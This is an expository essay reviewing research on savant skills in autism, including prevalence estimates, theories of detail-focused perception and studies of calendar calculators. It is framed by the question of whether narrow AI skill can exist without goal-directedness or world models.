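# Islands of ability in people and narrow superhuman AI: do skill, goals and world models come apart?

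## What an island of ability is

An island of ability is a skill far above the general level of the person or system that has it. Kim Peek, who inspired the main character of the film *Rain Man*, could identify most classical compositions and say when each was published or first performed. Yet he depended on his father for many basic daily needs, according to Scientific American's *Islands of Genius* (2003). Stockfish, a chess program, beats the best human players but can only play chess.

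Cases like these suggest that a person or a program might reach an extreme level of skill in one field with little goal-directedness and without a model of the world for predicting consequences. If so, AI systems could become more capable without becoming more agentic, meaning better able to pursue goals over many steps and revise their plans when those fail. That would weaken the assumption, common among people who worry about advanced AI, that capability and agency will increase together. Whether research on people supports this argument depends first on who has these skills, how common they are and how advanced they get.

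### Autism, savants and the history of a name

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from behaviour. Hughes, Ward and colleagues describe it in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018) as difficulty in social communication together with repetitive routines, unusually narrow interests and atypical sensory sensitivity. They add that recent accounts also emphasise strengths, such as attention to detail.

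A savant is a person with an island of ability and either a developmental condition or a brain injury. The condition is often autism, but it can also be intellectual disability without autism, or a genetic condition such as Williams syndrome. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) built a registry of savants from letters, emails and press reports, leaving out 44 people who had no disability. About a tenth of the remaining 319 were "acquired" savants, whose skill appeared only after a head injury, a stroke, dementia or a similar event.

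The word "savant" once implied low general ability, but usage now varies. Pring notes in *Savant Talent* that it now also covers people with a developmental condition whose IQ may be in the normal range. Darold Treffert, the Wisconsin psychiatrist behind the registry, puts most savants' IQs between 50 and 70 but some at 125 or higher. In *Savant Syndrome* (2013), he calls the link with low IQ a misconception.

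A German journal published a case in 1783, before the condition had a name. In 1870 Edouard Séguin, a French physician who had emigrated to the United States, wrote of the "idiot savant" and of "the useless protrusion of a single faculty". The music theorist Joseph Straus found no earlier use of the term (*Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, 2014), though many accounts credit it to John Langdon Down, the English physician for whom Down's syndrome is named, who described ten cases in lectures in 1887. "Idiot" was then a clinical word for severe intellectual disability. Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" as a replacement in 1988, and *Rain Man*, released at the end of that year, made the autistic savant familiar to the public.

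Psychiatrists had noticed the connection with autism much earlier. Leo Kanner and Hans Asperger wrote the founding descriptions of autism in the 1940s. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) reports that Kanner noted special talents in six of eleven children, and Asperger in three of four.

### Fields, grades and the level of the sea

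Savant skills cluster in a few fields. Treffert lists music, art, calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a given date), mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skill, always with a deep memory for material in that field. Sometimes the memory is itself the skill. Among 281 people in the registry whose skills dated from childhood, the principal skill was music for 25%, memory for 20%, art for 19%, mathematics for 11% and calendar calculation for only 5%. By contrast, a Finnish survey of institutions in 2000 found calendar calculation in 62% of the savants there. Much of the difference is probably because the registry gave each person one principal skill, and calendar calculation often accompanies another. In the registry, 45% of the childhood-onset savants had several skills.

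Treffert sorts savants into grades, on a scale he admits is subjective.

- *Splinter skills* are the most common: an obsessive store of licence plates, birthdays, train schedules or sports trivia.
- *Talented* savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that stands out against their own limitations and also against the abilities of their peers.
- *Prodigious* savants have a skill that would be exceptional in anyone. Treffert calls them extraordinarily rare.

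A splinter skill stands out only in comparison with the person's other abilities, while a prodigious savant's skill is exceptional compared with the whole population. An argument about extreme skill needs evidence about prodigious savants, but most of the numbers in the literature are about people who don't meet that standard.

The height of an island also depends on how researchers measure the person's general ability. They usually use one of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which rely heavily on spoken questions and answers. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual pattern puzzles, needs hardly any language. In the Montreal sample that Meilleur and colleagues studied, the 171 people who took a Wechsler test scored on average 0.85 standard deviations below the norm, while the 150 who took the Raven scored 0.54 above it. Most of them took both tests, so the choice of test changes the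 measured general level by something like 20 IQ points. Laurent Mottron, the psychiatrist on that team, told The Transmitter's *Extraordinary minds* that "there is a bell curve in savantism", and the article reports that many supposed islands disappear when researchers use a more suitable test.

That seems right for many cases, particularly people with little speech whose low score reflects the language of the test. It explains Peek less well, because his limits showed in daily life as well as in his test scores. But for some savants, "low general ability" reflects the test as much as the person. Any argument from these people to a general rule about narrow skill therefore depends partly on which test set the baseline.

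### How many autistic people have such a skill

Estimates of the share of autistic people who have an island of ability range from about a tenth to nearly two thirds. The best known are from Rimland (1978), Bölte and Poustka (2004), Howlin and colleagues (2009), and Meilleur and colleagues. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) has the largest recent sample.

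| Study | People | What counted as a skill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 5,400 autistic children | Any special ability that parents reported in a postal survey | 9.8% (531) |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 autistic people aged 6–49 | Present skill above the person's own level and above that expected for their age, from a parent interview | 13% (33) |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 autistic people aged 11–55 | Present skill reported by parents, or an outstanding score on one part of an IQ test | 28.5% (39) |
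| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 autistic people aged 2–39 | Same interview as Bölte and Poustka, but present or past skill | 62.6% (159) |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 autistic children | Same interview, present skill only, memory left out | 25.9% (712) |

Rimland's survey is the source of the "one in ten" figure that still circulates. It relied on parents' reports without checking them, and the abilities they listed included extrasensory perception. Treffert and Rebedew, whose own registry also lists extrasensory perception, point out that recording such a report does not confirm it. But its inclusion in Rimland's survey shows that parents' impressions were counted in the final figure with little filtering.

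The Howlin study identified 39 people with a skill by combining two methods. Parents of 93 participants answered a questionnaire, and about 24 of them described an outstanding skill. Separately, 87 participants took a Wechsler test, and about 23 had at least one subtest score well above the population norm and even further above their own average. About eight people were in both groups. The rate for the full sample is 39 of 137, or 28.5%, which is probably a little low because it counts people with missing data as people without a skill. The Transmitter instead reports 39 of 93, or roughly 40%, which divides the total from both methods by the number of people in the questionnaire group alone. Hughes and colleagues cite the study for "up to 37%", which matches neither figure.

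Bölte and Poustka found skills in 13% of participants, while Meilleur and colleagues found them in 62.6%, although both groups studied 254 people and used the same standard interview with parents and the same threshold. Meilleur and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because they also counted skills that a person had shown in the past and then lost. Their own data make this doubtful as the main reason, since only about 5% had lost all their skills, and counting only present skills would have lowered the figure only slightly. Their participants also had a higher average IQ (87 against 73), and skills were more common at higher IQ, which must account for some of the difference. The rest may come from how interviewers at each clinic scored parents' answers, because the threshold ("above that expected for their age") leaves a good deal to judgment, but nobody has shown this directly.

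Daniel and Menashe's figure is probably lower partly because they left out memory, the most common skill among the Montreal participants. Just over half of them had it.

The share of people with a reported skill also varies with age. In Montreal it rose from 28% at ages two to five to 78% at fourteen and over. A survey of young children will therefore find fewer skills than a survey of adults, even with the same questions.

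Meilleur and colleagues also ran a laboratory test that did not depend on parents' reports. They gave autistic and non-autistic volunteers a difficult block-design puzzle, in which they had to rebuild a printed pattern out of coloured blocks, and a task of telling apart tones of slightly different pitch. A "peak" was a score at least one standard deviation above the person's own Wechsler IQ. Of 40 autistic participants, 23 had a peak on at least one task, compared with 5 of 38 in the non-autistic group. So an uneven profile is a real feature of autism, not only a product of parents' reports. But a peak in this sense is modest, and it did not reliably accompany a talent in the matching field. People whose parents reported a drawing or spatial skill were no more likely than others of similar IQ to have a peak on the block puzzle.

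Across these studies, autistic people with a special skill tend to have higher general ability than autistic people without one. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, the average IQ was 96 for children with a reported skill and 76 for the rest. Howlin's team found no one with such a skill whose non-verbal IQ was below 50. Part of this pattern may be that parents notice skills more readily in children who can talk about them. Still, the popular picture of an extreme gift that compensates for the most severe disability fits famous individuals better than it fits the surveys.

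### Are the skills superhuman?

Few reports of savant feats include timings, and the timed feats are less strange than the legends. Pring reports that a savant known as H.P. recognised 6,907 as a prime number in 5.5 seconds and 4,517 in 34.7 seconds. Showing that 6,907 is prime by plain division takes 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, so 5.5 seconds is very quick, though H.P. could have guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question. H.P. also took 21 seconds to square 476 and 8 seconds to square 29, which an adult with some practice in mental arithmetic can match.

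Calendar calculators also vary widely in speed. M.W. needed 1.9 seconds for 15 December 1964, J.P. needed 10 seconds for 1 April 1850, and H.P. needed 50.8 seconds for 7 January 613. Pring thinks that people overrate this skill because they do not realise how regular the calendar is. For instance, 1 November always falls on the same weekday as 1 March. Treffert regards the savants' version as a mystery but agrees that anyone can learn to do it with effort. Hughes and colleagues used tutorials to teach calendar calculation to autistic savants who did not already have the skill, autistic adults with no savant skill and non-autistic adults. The savants approached the learning differently, but the experiment makes sense only if other people can learn the skill too.

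People without a savant diagnosis can also reach very high levels of skill through training. Hughes and colleagues note that memory athletes can recite thousands of digits of pi after long practice with mnemonic techniques. Wim Klein, a professional calculator, said he immediately recognized 3,844 as 62 squared. Savants' memory is also specialized, like that of other experts. Pring and colleagues tested calendar calculators and found that they had exceptional memories for calendar material but unexceptional memories for anything else. Chess players' memory is similarly exceptional for chess positions but not for other material.

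Musical skill is harder to time, but Treffert summarises studies that compared savants directly with other people who had musical training. In a 1987 study, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six children with two years of musical training, which is weak evidence of extraordinary talent. In 1989 Beate Hermelin and colleagues, Treffert among them, compared Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist with a developmental disability, with a professional musician. Both heard a piece by Grieg and one by Bartók and improvised on each. The researchers judged both to have a high degree of musical ability and attributed the differences to taste and personality. On this evidence Lemke was as good as a professional, which is remarkable for someone with a measured IQ of 58 but not superhuman.

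Treffert makes the stronger claim that Lemke, at fourteen, played back Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto flawlessly after hearing it once as the theme of a television film. Straus, after watching the extensive video record, describes good but unexceptional technique, an unusually retentive memory that is "hardly flawless", and a repertoire with no piece longer than a few minutes. Straus's more modest account has better support, since recordings are better evidence than recollection.

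The most famous story is less reliable. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins who exchanged six-digit prime numbers as a game. As Yamaguchi (2006) retells it in a letter to a journal, Sacks joined in with the help of a book of primes of up to ten digits, and the twins replied with a twelve-digit one. No ordinary book could have held a complete table, because there are about 455 million primes below ten billion, and Sacks had no way of checking the longest numbers. In December 2025 Rachel Aviv reported in the *New Yorker* on Sacks's private journals, where, according to Psychiatric Times (2026), he admitted to inventing parts of his cases. In one entry, quoted in *The Lies and Falsifications of Oliver Sacks*, he wrote that he had given patients "powers (starting with powers of speech) which they do not have". Although this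 does not prove that he invented the twins' primes, it makes the story too unreliable to base an argument on.

Claims that someone can count a heap of spilled objects at a glance, or remember every word they have ever heard, deserve the same caution until someone tests them. Pring's review of the research finds that savants' output is rarely an exact copy of what they saw or heard. That is a reason for caution about popular accounts that Stephen Wiltshire, the British autistic artist who draws astonishing pictures of whole cityscapes from memory, gets even the number of windows right.

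Many savants differ from other experts in how they acquire their skill. In 1977 the psychologist Lorna Selfe described Nadia, an autistic girl who drew in perspective from the age of three and a half, with no training and almost no language. Many adult artists can do this, but almost no other small children can. Similarly, a savant pianist may play no better than other professionals, but very few of them are unable to live alone. The documented cases therefore show expert-level skill in people who would not be expected to have it, rather than skill beyond that of the best trained people, which a chess program like Stockfish has.

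### The dispute over the label

Straus objects to the category "savant" and would speak instead of "autistic people who are good at things". He argues that the medical view presents the skill as a freakish exception to a general defect, and encourages audiences to pity the person and marvel at the performance. He reviews ten musicians whom others have labelled savants and finds people who chose an activity that suited them and worked at it. Thomas Wiggins, who was born into slavery in Georgia and toured the United States and Europe as "Blind Tom", had professional teachers throughout his career and practised diligently, but his managers made more money by presenting him as untaught. In Straus's view, the skill exists because of the autism. It grows out of the intense special interests that many autistic people have, and is labelled savant only when the wider culture admires the interest,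 so a child who plays Chopin gets more attention than one who knows every train timetable.

Much of this is persuasive. The parent interview behind several of the prevalence figures covers a short list of fields, including music, drawing and calculation, so it favours what the culture values. The cases of Wiggins and Lemke show how easily showmanship and affection can exaggerate accounts of a person's abilities.

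The proposal has trouble explaining savants who are not autistic, since autism cannot be the reason for their skills. In the registry, a quarter of those whose skills dated from childhood had some other condition, and Treffert had earlier estimated a half. Neither figure comes from a proper sample, since the registry grew out of unsolicited reports. But institutional surveys also find savants, though rarely, among people with intellectual disability in general. An American survey in 1977 counted 54 among roughly 90,000 residents, and the Finnish one found 45 among 31,300, or about 1 in 700. (Treffert's papers give 1 in 1,400, which looks like a misreading of the Finnish rate of 1.43 per thousand.)

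Straus's claim that most autistic people have a special interest doesn't imply that most have a special skill. Even in Montreal, with the most generous count of the five, more than a third had no special skill that their parents could name, and in Daniel and Menashe's much larger sample about three quarters had none of the skills they counted. Autism and savant skill overlap, but findings about one don't automatically apply to the other. An experiment on planning or goals in autistic people who have no unusual skill may be little evidence about savants, and a study of a single savant is even weaker evidence about autistic people in general.

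## Detail-focused thinking: weak central coherence and its revisions

Weak central coherence, the theory that autistic people attend to details more than to the whole they form, gives one reason to suspect that savants lack a model of the world. Taken to an extreme, it would mean that someone could become brilliant at handling details because nothing in their mind combines them. Such a person would be close to a human example of extreme skill without a world model. The psychologists behind the theory had backed away from anything that strong by 2006, and later experiments have weakened the theory further.

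### The original theory and its tasks

In 1989 Uta Frith, a developmental psychologist in London, proposed that most people tend to combine information into something meaningful, so that they remember the gist of a story and forget its wording. She called this tendency central coherence and suggested that it is weak in autistic people. The theory could explain both difficulties and strengths, because someone with weak central coherence would often miss the context but would do well at any task in which focusing on the whole is a hindrance.

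The embedded figures test is a task of that kind. The participant looks for a simple shape inside a larger drawing, such as a triangle among the lines of a pram. Most people see a pram and have to work to find the triangle. In 1983 Amitta Shah and Frith found that autistic children did better at this than a matched comparison group, and they called the result an "islet of ability".

Block design is the kind of pattern-copying puzzle that the Montreal team used. In the standard version, participants work against the clock with blocks that each have two red sides, two white sides and two sides that are half red and half white. The printed pattern doesn't show where one block ends and the next begins, so participants have to break it up mentally before building it. In 1993 Shah and Frith again found that autistic people did better. When the printed pattern already had gaps between the blocks,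 however, the groups performed alike. This suggests that the advantage lay in breaking up the pattern, because skill at handling the blocks would have helped in both versions.

Navon figures, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in 1977, separate the two levels more directly. A typical one is a large H made of small Ls. The participant names either the large letter or the small ones while the experimenter records speed and errors. Most people find it harder to ignore the large letter when naming the small ones than to ignore the small letters when naming the large one. Weak central coherence predicts the opposite pattern in autistic people.

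Francesca Happé, who developed the theory with Frith, also looked for this weakness in reading. In 1997 she tested autistic people on homographs, words such as "tear" whose pronunciation depends on the sentence, and found that they had difficulty using the context. This test bears more directly on world models than tests using large letters made of small ones, because the reader has to work out what is happening in the sentence.

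### Three amendments and a rival theory

In 2006 Happé and Frith reviewed more than fifty studies and revised the theory in three ways. First, they had treated difficulty processing wholes as the core problem, but now allowed that superior processing of details might be primary. Second, they described weak coherence as a bias that a person can override when a task clearly calls for attention to the whole, rather than as a deficit. Third, they stopped using weak coherence to explain autistic people's social difficulties, which might exist alongside it.

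Other work supports the last two changes. *Pre-Attentional Effects on Global Precedence Processing in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2023) cites studies in which autistic children did better with wholes when told to attend to them, which is easier to explain as a habit than as a missing ability. In *Multiple cognitive capabilities/deficits in children with an autism* (2006), a focus on detail was widespread among autistic children but unrelated to their grasp of false belief, the idea that another person can believe something untrue. Their ability to integrate information, however, correlated with parts of executive function, the control of thought and action through planning, monitoring, inhibition and switching. A poor score on a task about wholes may therefore partly reflect trouble with planning or switching.

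Mottron and his colleagues proposed a rival theory, enhanced perceptual functioning, in 2001 and expanded it in 2006. According to this theory, autistic perception is stronger than usual and more independent of higher-level thinking, but autistic people can still perceive the whole. Most people automatically see the large H. Autistic people can see it just as well but don't do so automatically, so they may not report it unless asked. A later statement of the theory, *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* (2021), cites a 30% advantage for autistic people as a group in telling visual stimuli apart.

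Lahaie, Mottron and colleagues (2006), in *Face Perception in High-Functioning Autistic Adults*, tested the theory's claim about wholes. Most people find faces much harder to recognise upside down, which psychologists take as a sign that people rely on the arrangement of the features as well as the individual features. The autistic adults showed the normal effect, which suggests they used the arrangement too.

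The original version of weak coherence predicts that autistic people will be worse than others at processing wholes, even when they try. Enhanced perceptual functioning predicts that they will process wholes as well as anyone when they try, and will be better with details. The two theories made almost the same predictions about behaviour once Happé and Frith had replaced the deficit in processing wholes with a bias towards details.

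The two theories differ more about the brain, where enhanced perceptual functioning implies stronger responses in the areas that first receive sights and sounds. *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS* (2026) reports a test of this prediction that found no sign of stronger responses in brain scans of people watching films. The differences appeared in regions that combine information and help people understand one another. In one of these regions, the autistic group's activity followed simple visual features more than complex ones. These results favour weak coherence, but they come from a single dataset, and the researchers accept that subtle differences in the early areas could still contribute to the later ones.

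### The pooled results

Happé and Frith judged in 2006 that the evidence for a preference for detail was robust and the evidence about wholes was mixed. Van der Hallen, Evers and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Global Processing Takes Time* (2015), which combined results from 56 articles with about 1,000 autistic participants. Overall, the autistic participants scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than the non-autistic participants. This is a small difference, and means that the average non-autistic participant did better than about 59% of the autistic participants.

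That average mixes accuracy with speed, and details with wholes. The table separates them.

| What participants had to report | Information at the other level | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details | Absent or in agreement | −0.21 | −0.40 |
| Details | In conflict | +0.23 | −0.22 |
| The whole | Absent or in agreement | −0.15 | −0.52 |
| The whole | In conflict | +0.03 | −0.98 |

Only the effect of −0.98 differed reliably from zero. At that size, about five in six autistic participants would be slower than the average non-autistic participant. Van der Hallen and colleagues conclude that autistic people see the whole as accurately as others but more slowly, especially when the details conflict with it.

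There is reasonable evidence that wholes are harder than details. With speed and accuracy combined, the difference was −0.47 for wholes and −0.01 for details. The evidence is weaker that the difficulty is specifically one of speed and arises mainly when details conflict. A formal test did not confirm that the gap between speed and accuracy varied across the four rows (p = 0.39). Half of the speed measurements also came from Navon-type figures, so the slowness may be partly specific to that kind of stimulus.

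The finding of no advantage with details also needs care. On embedded figures, the pooled estimate put autistic people ahead in speed by 0.55 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from about −0.2 to 1.3. This neither confirms nor refutes Shah and Frith's 1983 result, and *Figure disembedding facility and reduced left visual field bias* (2025) still treats the advantage as real. On block design, the estimated advantage in accuracy was only 0.16. The largest advantage, 1.47, was in accuracy on Navon-type figures, but 16 of the 17 results behind it came from one study of 15 autistic participants.

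Publication bias may also have made the autistic groups' results look better than they were. A statistical check suggested that about 50 results unfavourable to them were missing from the literature. If so, the overall difference would be −0.65. Such corrections are rough, particularly when studies disagree as much as these do, but this one gives no reason to expect that unpublished work would reveal a general advantage.

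Moving displays require people to combine information over time as well as space. Van der Hallen, Manning and colleagues (2019), in *Global Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, pooled 48 articles on two tasks:

- *Coherent motion*: some of the dots on a screen drift in the same direction while the rest move at random. Researchers find the smallest share of drifting dots at which the viewer can tell the direction. No single dot gives the answer.
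- *Biological motion*: a few points of light move as if they were attached to a person walking or dancing. The viewer has to recognise the figure, or tell it apart from a scrambled version.

The overall difference was −0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to −0.17, and it was about the same for both tasks. Neither age nor IQ explained the variation among studies. The studies averaged only 34 participants, but consistently detecting a difference this small takes more than 200. This helps explain why individual studies contradicted one another for so long.

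Unlike the difference with still pictures, this one appeared in accuracy as well as speed. People who combine information slowly may make mistakes because a moving display changes before they have finished. But the 2019 analysis could not establish the cause, and differences in attention or motivation might contribute.

Researchers still disagree about how fundamentally autistic and non-autistic people differ in combining details into a whole. *Visual Integration Mechanisms in Young Adults with High and Low Autistic Traits* (2026) proposes that many perceptual differences in autism stem from less efficient integration of visual information. *The “Tetris effect”* (2025), by contrast, reports that autistic and non-autistic people share an implicit drive to see parts as a coherent whole.

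### One cognitive style or several

"Detail-focused" sounds like a stable trait of a person, like height. If it is, someone who tends to focus on details in one task should also do so in other tasks and when retested a week later.

Schweigkofler, Stuit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Navon*, checked both points with 75 British adults not selected for autism. The participants did a Navon task with the letters H and T, and the Kimchi-Palmer task, which also uses large shapes made of small ones. In one version of the Kimchi-Palmer task, participants see a figure and then pick which of two others resembles it more, one with the same overall shape or one with the same small elements.

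Preferences in the Kimchi-Palmer task were fairly stable over the week, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sessions (1 would be perfect agreement). The Navon result was much less stable, at about 0.4. Results on the two tasks were barely related, with correlations ranging from about −0.3 to 0.1. The sample of 35 people was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but too small to rule out a weak relationship. Elizabeth Milne and Marcin Szczerbinski had already found in 2009 that few of 14 tasks that supposedly measure central coherence were related to each other.

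These results are compatible with the slower responses to wholes in autistic groups, because a task can separate two groups on average even if it ranks individuals poorly. Scores on the tasks may also correlate more strongly among autistic people, whom Schweigkofler's team did not set out to recruit. But the results count against explaining a particular savant's skill by a general style of thinking. A person who finds hidden triangles quickly may be no slower than anyone else to see the large H, so a single test cannot establish how that person handles parts and wholes in general.

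### Savant artists

Drawing is a good candidate for a savant skill that a focus on detail could explain. To draw realistically, an artist has to see the actual lines and angles in a scene, and knowing what the objects are can interfere. In *Local and global processing in savant artists with autism* (2010), Pring, Ryder and colleagues compared nine autistic savant artists with four other groups of nine. An independent art examiner had judged the savants' work good enough for entry to art school, so they count as talented on Treffert's scale, though not necessarily as prodigious.

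| Group | Average non-verbal IQ | Block design score (population average 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Savant artists | 84 | 12.2 |
| Autistic adults without artistic talent | 82 | 8.2 |
| Non-autistic adults, nearly all with learning difficulties | 84 | 6.9 |
| Art students | 114 | 14.2 |
| Psychology students | 116 | 12.0 |

The savants scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the population average on block design, while their non-verbal IQ was about one standard deviation below average. This is a clear island of ability, but not an extreme one, since the psychology students scored just as well.

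The comparison with other autistic adults is the strongest evidence against the idea that autistic detail focus produces the talent. That group matched the savants in age, sex and IQ, yet scored four points lower and did not differ reliably from the adults with learning difficulties, so autism alone does not explain the savants' advantage. The psychology students also count against the idea, because they were as good as the savants at breaking up patterns but had no particular interest in art. That ability therefore can't be enough to make an artist.

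By contrast, a 1995 study by Pring and two colleagues had found that autistic adults without artistic talent did about as well as savant artists on abstract block patterns. The groups were so small that the two studies may disagree by chance.

The savants' performance on embedded figures is unclear, because the 2010 paper contradicts itself. Pring and colleagues report in the results section that the savants found the hidden shapes faster than the autistic comparison group, but write in the abstract and discussion that the savants had no such advantage. Their main explanation depends on the savants having no advantage. They suggest that savant artists are especially good at turning what they see into hand movements, which block design requires and embedded figures mostly does not. If the results section is correct, the savants were better at both tasks and this explanation loses most of its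 support.

One part of the experiment did test whether meaning matters, by hiding some shapes in pictures of familiar objects and others in abstract designs. If autistic people do well because they pay less attention to meaning, they should have had a larger advantage with the familiar objects, but no group did. Pring and colleagues conclude that the skill is perceptual, although nine people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect of meaning.

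The savants spent about ten hours a week on their art, and years of drawing could have improved their block design scores. Testing them after the talent had developed cannot establish whether their skill at block design helped cause the talent or resulted from it.

Outside art, there is little evidence linking a focus on detail to talent. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* notes that one proposal for such a link relied only on parents' reports about their children. Hughes and colleagues suggest that talent grows from attention to detail combined with other traits, and the savants they studied reported about as much focus on detail as other autistic adults did. Supporters of enhanced perceptual functioning also think that strong perception needs something more to become a savant skill, and Mottron later proposed "veridical mapping", an ability to match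 structures that correspond to each other.

### What a preference for detail leaves open

None of these tasks tests whether someone has a world model, an internal structure that lets them predict what will follow from something, even in situations they have never met. In Schweigkofler's experiment, a Navon figure stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, and participants had nothing to predict. We can't tell from how quickly a person sees the large H whether they know what will happen if they miss the last bus.

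The results on accuracy also make it hard to treat detail focus as an inability to represent the whole. A participant who completes a block pattern has reproduced the whole pattern. Nadia, the autistic girl who drew in perspective at three and a half, must have kept the sizes and positions of things consistent across the page. She might have done this by copying a remembered image piece by piece, so her drawings don't prove that she had a model of the scene. But someone who saw only fragments would be unlikely to produce them.

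Happé's reading experiment is the most relevant to world models. A reader who fails to use the context of a sentence might not understand the situation it describes. They might equally be able to work it out but not do so automatically, as the revised theory would predict. Pronunciation errors alone cannot show which is true, so an experimenter would also have to ask the reader what is happening or what is likely to happen next.

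Attention to detail might even help someone build a model. *Talent in autism* argues that excellent attention to detail produces talent only when it is directed at rules of the form "if p, then q". The researchers call a strong drive to find such rules hyper-systemizing. A domain model, which is a world model limited to one field, consists of rules of this kind. For example, 1 March and 1 November always fall on the same weekday, and someone who notices this small detail can use it for any year, including years they have never looked up.

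## World models: what savants know about calendars and music

A world model lets a person predict what will happen in cases they have never seen, whereas a lookup table only stores questions and their answers. Someone who has memorised a bus timetable can say when the 8.15 gets into town, but they also need to understand the traffic to estimate when it will arrive if it leaves late on a snowy morning.

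A domain model of the calendar, chess or harmony is much narrower than a broad world model, which covers ordinary life, including how objects behave, what people want and what they are likely to do about it. Each kind of model needs its own evidence, because a person could have an excellent model of the calendar and a poor model of nearly everything else.

Calendar calculation is the savant skill that best lends itself to the question. The field is small, its rules are exact, and an experimenter can check every answer. Three kinds of evidence help to tell a model from a memorised list:

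- *New cases.* A list is useless for any date that isn't on it. A person with a model can go on to years for which they have never seen a calendar.
- *Reversed questions.* The experimenter gives the weekday and asks for the dates. A person who has learned a list in one direction has to search through it to answer.
- *Errors that follow the structure of the field.* Gaps in a memorised list should fall wherever the person studied least. A person who calculates and forgets a leap day will be wrong by exactly one weekday.

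### How little a calendar calculator needs to store

Two dates fall on the same weekday whenever the number of days between them is a multiple of seven. In 2015, 8 January was a Thursday. 8 October came 273 days later, which is 39 weeks, so it was also a Thursday. 8 November came 31 days after that, or four weeks and three days, so it was a Sunday. January and October match in every ordinary year, as do February, March and November, April and July, and September and December. Leap years have different groups because of the extra day in February.

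An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so a given date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and can be ordinary or leap, so there are only 14 possible yearly calendars. Their sequence normally repeats every 28 years, because 28 years with seven leap days last 10,227 days, or exactly 1,461 weeks. The calendar for 1998 was therefore the same as for 1970.

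Some century years interrupt this cycle. The Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in years divisible by 100 but not by 400 (University of Arizona, *Keeping time*), so 1900 had no 29 February and 2100 will have none. Any 400 years last 146,097 days, or exactly 20,871 weeks, so the calendar repeats every 400 years.

These regularities greatly reduce what a person has to remember. The table compares three ways of covering every date from 1901 to 2000.

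| What the person stores | Number of items | What the person has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Every date with its weekday | 36,525 dates | Nothing |
| The 14 yearly calendars, and which one each year uses | 14 calendars and 100 years | Which calendar to consult |
| The weekday of 1 January for 28 years, and a shift for each month | 40 numbers | A few additions, leaving out whole weeks |

Someone using the last method could also find the weekday of 8 November 2015. They would subtract 28 years to reach 1987, recall that 1 January 1987 was a Thursday, and add November's shift of three days to get Sunday. Going from the 1st to the 8th adds a whole week, so the answer is still Sunday.

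### Two calculators who looked alike

Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants* (2007), questioned two people, DG on about 1,900 dates and RN on about 2,500. DG was nine when testing began and had an IQ of 52, while RN was 33 and had an IQ of 104. On the years each knew best, both were right about 80% of the time and took around five seconds to answer, so in a demonstration they would have seemed to have the same skill.

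Neither did well with new cases. Both knew the calendar for only a few decades, roughly those of their own lives, and apparently neither had noticed its 28-year cycle. For the years 2008 to 2020, RN was right 16.5% of the time, compared with the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven weekdays.

In 2003 Kennedy and Squire gave DG and RN a harder task. They read out two dates from an unnamed year with their weekdays, such as Wednesday 22 January and Sunday 5 October, then asked for the weekdays of other dates in that year. DG answered 78 of 79 questions correctly, taking a few seconds over each. RN got 11 of 60, about chance level, and said he had mostly guessed. The researchers also included a pair of dates whose weekdays couldn't occur in the same year. DG took unusually long over it, and when they asked whether it was possible, he thought for a few more seconds and said it wasn't.

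A second task gave similar results. DG looked for one second at a calendar page showing a single month from a year outside his range, such as May 2063. He then correctly named the weekday for 68 of 72 dates in other months of that year, compared with 10 of 72 before seeing the page. RN saw each page for 10 to 30 seconds and got 7 of 20 right.

Kennedy and Squire think that DG and RN had both memorised the possible yearly calendars, RN less completely, and that DG may have read his answers off a mental picture. DG could still have had a model of the calendar. He could work out the rest of a year from a fragment of it, and could tell when two fragments didn't fit together, which a list of dates alone wouldn't allow. But he seems to have modelled only the single year, without the rule that leads from one year to the next. RN answered ordinary questions nearly as well with much less of this structure,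 although his IQ was about 50 points higher and he was far better at arithmetic.

### Going beyond the printed calendar

Other savants reach years that they can hardly have memorised. Kennedy and Squire cite Donny, whose range runs from the year 1 to 9999, and mention savants who repeatedly added or subtracted 28 in writing until they reached a year they knew. *Memory, Rule, And Arithmetic In Calendar Calculation* (Thioux, Klaiman and Schultz, 2008) restates a proposal by the researchers who studied Donny that such people combine a large store of memorised dates with some calendar rules and simple arithmetic.

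*Calendar calculating in savants with autism and healthy calendar calculators* (Dubischar-Krivec, Neumann and colleagues, 2008) compared three autistic savants with three calendar calculators without autism. The savants were faster and more accurate on dates from the past 50 years, but the researchers found no difference for the next 50. They suggest that the non-savants used calendar rules throughout, while the savants also drew on memory for the past and present. With only three people in each group, the lack of a difference for future dates means little by itself.

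A single case also suggests this. De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro (2015), in *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, studied FB, a 24-year-old with Asperger syndrome who named the right weekday for 98.2% of dates across 40 years. He took longer the further a date lay in the future, as he would if he were working it out step by step. He did not slow down in this way for past dates, where he seemed to rely mainly on memory.

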